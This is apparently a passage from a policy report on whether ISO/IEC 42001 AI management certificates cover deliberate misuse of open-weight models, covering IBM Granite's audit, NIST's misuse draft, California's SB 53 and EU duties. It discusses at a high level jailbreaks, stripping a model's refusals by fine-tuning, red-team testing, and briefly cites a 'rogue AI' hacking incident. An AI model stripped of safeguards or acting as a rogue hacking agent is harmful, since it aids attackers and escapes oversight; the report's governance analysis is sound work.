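IBM, which publishes its Granite language models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, already holds an accredited certificate for the management system behind them. Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, report that the American certifier Schellman carried out the audit, that the process took less than three months, and that it ended with no nonconformities. They put downloads of Granite at more than 30 million.

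IBM's announcement is undated, but the certificate probably dates from September 2025. In *IBM Granite 4.0*, which announced a new generation of the models, Soule and Bergmann wrote that the certification had come "earlier this month". IBM released those models on 2 October, so Soule and Bergmann probably wrote that in September. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, published the day after the release, also mentions the certification.

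Three months is quick compared with the six to twelve that Infosecurity Magazine gives as typical, although the two figures may not cover the same work. According to the AIQI Consortium, the length of an audit depends on the organisation's size, complexity and experience with other standards, and does not include preparation. IBM is a large company that has been through many audits, so the speed is not evidence that Schellman was careless.

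According to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, IBM said that its auditor, Schellman, could see Granite's training data directly. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* describes an audit of the company's "training, testing and data governance practices". A clean result means that Schellman found no unmet requirement in what it examined, but it doesn't show how broadly the auditors interpreted "foreseeable misuse" or whether they asked about weapons.

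The scope is also narrower than some of the publicity suggests. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes the certificate as covering the management system for the Granite language models, which leaves out Granite's speech and forecasting models. Soule and Bergmann call Granite 4.0 "the world’s first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification", and TechRepublic also describes the models as certified. That wording is inaccurate because the certificate covers a management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

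An auditor might also ask about Granite's intended use. Gauthier and Leist write that certification gives companies a trusted foundation for using the models in "high-stakes contexts", including healthcare. Yet the terms of IBM's hosted service state that it is not intended for high-risk uses as the EU's AI Act defines them. "High-stakes" and "high-risk" don't mean exactly the same thing, but the advertisement could easily mislead a hospital.

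### What IBM publishes about deliberate misuse

IBM recognises that people may use its models to do harm on purpose. *Dangerous use risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's public catalogue of AI risks, warns that people might use generative models "with the sole intention of harming people" and gives cyberattacks as an example. It adds that developers must carefully evaluate and properly govern a model with this potential. IBM's *Responsible Use Guide* lists "malicious use", which includes illegal activities, violence and extremism, first among seven categories of risk for which the Granite team creates safety training examples.

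IBM also has a policy, reproduced by Stanford CRFM, on "critical misuse incidents" involving its open models. The policy defines these as uses that lead to material real-world harm, such as malicious misinformation or cyberattacks with foreign backing. Executives decide what counts as material, and the team tries to respond within 48 hours. A company with such a policy could not credibly tell an auditor that deliberate misuse of its open models was unforeseeable.

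IBM publishes much less about how it measures the danger. Asked which risks it considered when developing Granite, it listed explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. Instructions for a weapon could fall under harmful information or violence, but IBM named neither weapons nor cyberattacks. Most of these answers concern Granite 3, so IBM may have changed its practice since.

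A Granite model must score at least 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of questions that IBM researchers designed to provoke harmful answers, before it can be released. The score is an average over seven categories, so a model that scored 0.9 in six of them and only 0.2 on violence would still pass with exactly 0.8. The model that IBM reported scored between 0.81 and 0.87 in every category. But these scores come from the unaltered model, so they are poor evidence about weapons uplift from open weights, which users can alter.

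IBM also paid two security companies, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its Granite models before release. It later offered researchers up to $100,000 for finding flaws, including jailbreaks. IBM now reports that its own tests include attacks that develop over several messages and adapt to the model's replies. It told Stanford CRFM that it did not work with any government or AI safety institute to evaluate Granite after development.

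IBM's control over use is limited even where it hosts the model. It does not monitor or log what customers of its watsonx service type into the models, which gives them privacy that many businesses want, and it has no data on outside use through any channel. The service's terms ban malware and deceptive impersonation, and IBM enforces its use policy partly by asking customers to report high-risk activity themselves and suspending those who break the rules. IBM places no restrictions on people who download the weights and gives them only a list of recommended and discouraged uses.

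In 2024 IBM also signed international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), its public account of how it meets them, describes its governance structures and support for open development in general terms. It does not set a level of weapons uplift at which IBM would withhold a model.

Granite's size may explain some of this. The largest of the four models IBM released in October 2025 had 32 billion parameters, and IBM describes its focus as small models for lower-risk work. Such a model may add very little to what a weapon-maker can get from stronger open models, and a short assessment that gave evidence of this could be adequate.

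IBM may also have assessed weapons uplift in detail without publishing the results. Unlike Alder, which never mentions misuse, IBM addresses it in its public documents, at least as a matter of company policy. But those documents don't show whether its impact assessment covers malicious fine-tuning. The missing evidence is a reason not to cite the certificate as proof that IBM or Schellman considered weapons, but it doesn't justify accusing IBM of ignoring them.

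### What other developers say their certificates cover

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, announced its certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman also issued this one, six months before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Anthropic describes the certificate as independent validation of a framework to identify, assess and reduce risks from its AI systems, including "rigorous testing and monitoring". The announcement does not mention weapons or misuse.

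Anthropic has a separate policy for severe dangers, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and describes the certificate as building on that work. A certified provider may include such a policy in its management system, for example by using the policy's limits as risk criteria. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed them. But the standard does not require such a policy, so readers will learn more about how Anthropic handles weapons uplift from the policy than from the certificate.

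Other companies publish more exact statements of scope. ServiceNow, which sells business software, limits its certificate to the management system supporting ServiceNow AI, in the roles of AI producer and AI provider. The scope includes tools that use other companies' models, and ServiceNow cites version 1.0 of its statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025. Oracle names the cloud services that its certificates from Schellman cover, including one for generative AI. A customer can tell from these statements whether a certificate covers a particular product, but not how the company dealt with any given risk.

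IBM calls itself the first developer of open models to get this certification. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, called it only "one of the first". Other developers of open models, including Chinese and Korean ones, may also hold certificates. Granite is a poor guide to how their auditors would treat much more capable models. An auditor of a company like Z.ai would face evidence of hacking ability that has no obvious parallel in IBM's case.

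### What outsiders cannot see

A certificate usually names the documents that would answer these questions but doesn't include them. *Certificate* (2026), which the Austrian certifier CIS issued to the software companies Semantic Web Company and Ontotext, is typical. It gives the companies' addresses, its validity dates, and the version, date and spreadsheet name of their statement of applicability. A reader can't learn from the certificate which controls the companies left out.

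Public registers may contain even less. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and a general description of ISO/IEC 42001, but no scope, statement of applicability or impact assessment.

Companies seldom publish their impact assessments or risk criteria, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets them decide who may see the results. Audit reports are normally confidential too. Birch's and Cedar's certificates could therefore look identical to an outsider, even though Birch never considered weapons and Cedar accepted the risk. Alder's certificate would look the same if its auditor happened to sample the wrong records.

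There are sometimes good reasons for this secrecy. A full account of how a model could help with a weapon might help someone build one, and a list of jailbreaks that worked would be useful to criminals. But a provider could safely disclose whether it had assessed deliberate misuse, whether it had tested the weights after removing the refusals, and who accepted the residual risk. A large customer also has the bargaining power to ask to read the statement of applicability or the assessment under a confidentiality agreement, while the pensioner who might lose her savings does not.

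Outsiders can prompt a certifier to look again by filing a complaint. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for certifiers, requires them to have a process for handling complaints about the organisations they certify and allows them to investigate complaints through short-notice audits. A researcher who showed that Alder's published model could help novices make a weapon could send the evidence to Alder's certifier. The evidence alone would not establish a nonconformity, since ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't forbid publishing such a model, but the certifier could check the impact assessment to see whether Alder had considered the possibility.

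## Which other rules make deliberate misuse a provider's concern?

Birch, the hypothetical provider that left criminals out of its impact assessment, had no duties beyond ISO/IEC 42001. Most real providers are also bound by laws and contracts. If one of these requires a provider to guard against its model helping with weapons, that requirement can become part of the audit, whatever "foreseeable misuse" means in clause 6.1.4.

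### How an outside duty gets into an audit

Clauses 4.1 and 4.2 bring the law, regulators' guidelines and interested parties' requirements into a provider's planning. Clause 5.2 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that includes "a commitment to meet applicable requirements". ISO/IEC (2023) defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", so one can come from a contract or an established custom as well as a law.

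The provider has to consider outside requirements when it sets the scope of its management system under clause 4.3 and when it plans for risks under clause 6.1.1. A company may still leave its open-model laboratory out of the certificate, but it should be able to show that it considered the laws that apply there. If a law requires a control, the provider can no longer exclude that control on the ground that no outside rule calls for it.

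For example, Dhiman reports that EU amendments agreed in May 2026 added bans, effective 2 December 2026, aimed at AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. A certified provider subject to these bans has to treat them as an external issue, and its auditor can ask what it changed in response. People generally make such images on purpose, so the auditor can raise deliberate misuse without first winning an argument about clause 6.1.4.

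Contracts can also make deliberate misuse a provider's concern. A bank that buys access to a hosted model might require the provider to test it every quarter against jailbreaks used for fraud. If the provider signs, the auditor can ask to see the tests. Such contracts do little about misuse of open weights, which most people download without negotiating anything.

The duty also has to apply to the provider. A law may cover only certain countries, companies above a certain size, or models that took a certain amount of computing to train. Beyond its legal duties, the provider has a good deal of choice. If a charity for fraud victims asks it to keep its weights private, clause 4.2 lets it consider the request and decline. It has much less freedom to disregard an applicable law, because doing so would contradict its own policy commitment.

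Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers, an auditor judges whether the management system can ensure that the provider meets its legal requirements, but a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. If the provider has identified the law, put somebody in charge of complying with it and followed its own procedure, the auditor will probably be satisfied, even if a court later finds that the provider broke the law.

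### NIST's steps for managing deliberate misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft guideline known as AI 800-1, addresses deliberate misuse much more explicitly than ISO/IEC 42001. It defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and excludes accidents. The European product-safety guide does almost the reverse, counting careless acts but not crimes as foreseeable misuse.

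A "dual-use foundation model" is, roughly, a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that is, or "could be easily modified" to be, very good at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. A model still qualifies, and the guideline still applies, if its developer has added safeguards to stop people using those abilities, such as training it to refuse questions about weapons.

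The first of NIST's seven objectives for developers is to identify potential misuse, preferably before training the model. The developer predicts the new model's capabilities from similar models already in use, and writes "threat profiles" that specify who might misuse it, for which tasks, and how this would cause harm. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST's examples of possible attackers include a violent group with some funding, a scientist with a doctorate, and a lone person with little expertise. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, considering the tools that attackers already have and physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials.

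Next, the developer plans its safeguards and decides what to do if they prove inadequate. The third objective is to protect the weights from theft where theft would be dangerous. NIST advises against developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy until the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

The fourth objective, measuring the risk, includes testing what the model can do and having a "red team" try to get past its safeguards. The fifth is to reduce the risk before release, and to change or delay the release if too much remains. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety because attackers may discover better techniques later, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks. After release, the developer monitors for misuse and responds to it. The last objective is for the developer to publish how it manages misuse, including its test results, as far as is safe.

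A provider that followed these steps could not do what Birch did, because writing a threat profile requires thinking about criminals. The steps would do less to constrain Cedar, which found a serious weapons risk and accepted it, because NIST, like ISO, lets each organisation decide how much risk it can tolerate. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) recommended adding risk thresholds, which could have made a decision like Cedar's harder to defend.

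### Open weights in the NIST draft

NIST applies the same seven objectives to open and closed models, but several of its recommendations matter most for open ones. It recommends that developers fine-tune a model, or use other methods, to bring out its full capabilities in tests. Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, from sending requests to a hosted service to holding the weights. If an attacker could spend more time or money than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. Testing the published model with its refusals in place would fall far short of these recommendations.

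NIST suggests offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and notes that developers have very few options for reversing a release. For weights that are already public, it recommends collecting reports of misuse and working with hosting platforms to deal with versions meant for misuse.

The second draft paid more attention to open developers than the first. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describes changes to help open developers apply the guidance proportionately, and a stronger emphasis on marginal risk. That emphasis favours open release when similar models are already available. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

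### A draft that seems to have stalled

NIST seems never to have finished AI 800-1. It released the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. The document cites a 2023 presidential order as one source of its authority, and the government rescinded that order the month the second draft appeared. NIST's March overview of its AI work (2026) lists guidelines AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a July paper on measuring how much language models help with weapons, still cites the January 2025 draft.

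The office that wrote it has also been renamed, from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI and more recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The US government is still working on AI misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a November report on incidents involving "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The report covers harms from misuse and proposes exploring new resources for model developers. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains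 hidden* (2026). Auditors can't compare a provider's work with the framework until it is published.

The AI 800-1 draft is voluntary, so an auditor could not record a nonconformity against a provider for ignoring it unless the provider had made the draft part of its own management system. The auditor could still draw good questions from it, such as why a provider tested only the unaltered model.

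### California's law on catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties.

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a framework for their frontier models, publish a report before making a new model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents. The framework explains, among other things, how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

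The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Even without the word "misuse", this definition covers a stranger who wants to build a weapon with downloaded weights, but not someone who defrauds a few pensioners, because the losses are far too small.

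The law is less clear about hacking. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step might fall outside that part of the definition. The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a model. This exclusion is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

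California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) treats publishing weights as deployment, because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. But it does not expressly require a developer to test what its model can do after fine-tuning. A developer must describe its own approach, which could pay little attention to altered weights. The law also states that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This supports a broader assessment, although it is a statement of intent and does not require testing.

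A provider could cite California's SB 53 and ISO/IEC 42001 in support of each other and still choose every limit itself. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious one to mention. But ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to law, contract and the organisation to decide which risks are unacceptable, and SB 53 lets the developer set its own thresholds.

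Even so, SB 53 would matter to a company like Birch if it were large enough. Birch would have to publish a framework covering AI help with biological weapons, and its auditor could compare that framework with its impact assessment. Outsiders could also read the framework, whereas impact assessments normally aren't public.

Lawmakers are still arguing about whether California's AI safety law is broad enough. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development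 and manage its risks better (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws on auditors. One creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and the other requires people who audit AI to register, starting in 2029. Neither requires developers to have an audit. The registration law might cover firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, depending on how broadly the state interprets it.

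### The EU's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Nannini and colleagues explain, these are models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (a tenth of California's threshold) or designated by the European Commission.

This difference can decide whether a model is covered. Researchers often estimate the computing used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of California's. If a company published that model in both places, its auditor could cite the EU's duties but not SB 53.

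A recital in the Act mentions "intentional misuse" and lower barriers to weapons development among the risks to consider. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Providers may also sign the EU's more specific code of practice for general-purpose models to help show compliance. Signatories promise safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Of these rules, the code comes closest to making providers assess their weights on the assumption that strangers will modify them.

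When a downstream actor modifies a model, the original provider remains responsible for the version it released. Someone who only removes its refusals changes too little to take on a provider's duties.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The May 2026 amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are separate.

### What does ISO's own risk guidance add?

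ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO's general risk management guide to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it only in notes, so a certified provider does not have to follow it.

ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance standard on AI risk management, adds very little on malicious actors. Its annex on risk sources has the same seven headings as Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001, and none of them covers people who intend harm. It does list security among the objectives an organisation might adopt, and a provider could start from that objective when addressing misuse. But it has no separate procedure for assessing model weights before they are published.

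| Rule | Whom it binds | Is deliberate misuse explicit? | Must weights be assessed as modifiable? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Nobody | Yes | Recommended | Draft from January 2025, apparently stalled |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Help with weapons is, but most fraud is outside the law | Not expressly | In force |
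| EU duties on systemic risk | Providers of the largest general-purpose models in the EU market | Yes, in a recital and the code of practice | Yes for signatories of the code, not expressly in the Act | In force |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nobody | No | No | Published |

A provider whose model falls below both computing thresholds might therefore face none of these duties, even if fine-tuning could make the model dangerous. Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 would still apply to it.

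### What could an amended standard say?

SC 42 could start by defining foreseeable misuse broadly enough to close gaps that providers might exploit, for example as "use outside the intended use that the organization can anticipate, including careless, malicious or unlawful use by any person". The definition could also include use of a component, such as a model's weights, which would answer the argument that a file of weights is not an AI system.

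The definition would make Birch's omission a clear nonconformity. It would not affect Cedar, which already considers criminals.

A second change could deal with releases that nobody can undo. Open-weight models "come with no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Clause 8.4could require an impact assessment before an organisation makes available anything it can't withdraw, including an assessment of versions that other people could readily create by modifying it. Clause 6.1.3 could require top management to approve the residual risk of that release separately, so that a company couldn't rely on an old approval for its hosted service.

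For more detail, SC 42 could look to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which complements a framework by the Chinese organisations Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It applies risk management to each stage of an open-weight release and lists malicious fine-tuning as one of the dangers. It also notes that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, wants open developers and their communities to define prohibited uses clearly and clarify their security duties.

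Neither change would prevent Cedar from publishing. Only a limit on acceptable risk would, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such limit for any other danger.

### The case for leaving the standard as it is

ISO wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". ISO intends organisations to combine it with other standards and frameworks that suit their work. Most of them will never publish a powerful model, so their auditors would mark a clause on open weights as not applicable. The clause might also be badly out of date by the time the national bodies approved it.

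Open models also vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argues against assessing them all under a single "open-weight" label. A duty to run adversarial fine-tuning tests makes sense for a model like GLM-5.3 but would waste money for a tiny model that sorts emails. SC 42 could limit the duty to models with dangerous abilities, but it would then have to define those abilities, which is still difficult.

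Another reason to wait is that, as NIST warns, methods for measuring misuse and testing safeguards are immature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. If ISO required a particular test now, providers might keep running it after attackers had found better methods. A clause about weapons could also make a certificate more misleading, because customers might read the clause as proof that a model was safe.

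These are good arguments against putting detailed tests into the standard, but they are much weaker against a definition. Organisations already have to assess foreseeable misuse, and leaving the term undefined spares them only the work of considering criminals. A better objection is that laws differ between countries. Speech that is unlawful in one may be protected in another, so a definition that mentioned unlawful use would need to allow for the applicable jurisdictions, as clause 6.1.4 already does for the assessment as a whole.

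For open weights, a companion standard may be better than a longer clause. In information security, ISO/IEC 27017 similarly adds guidance for cloud services to the general controls. A companion for publishers of general-purpose models could cover adversarial fine-tuning, staged release and altered copies, and SC 42 could revise it more often than the main standard. Providers could ignore it at first, but if large customers began to require it in their contracts, it would become part of the audit under clause 4.2, like any other outside duty.
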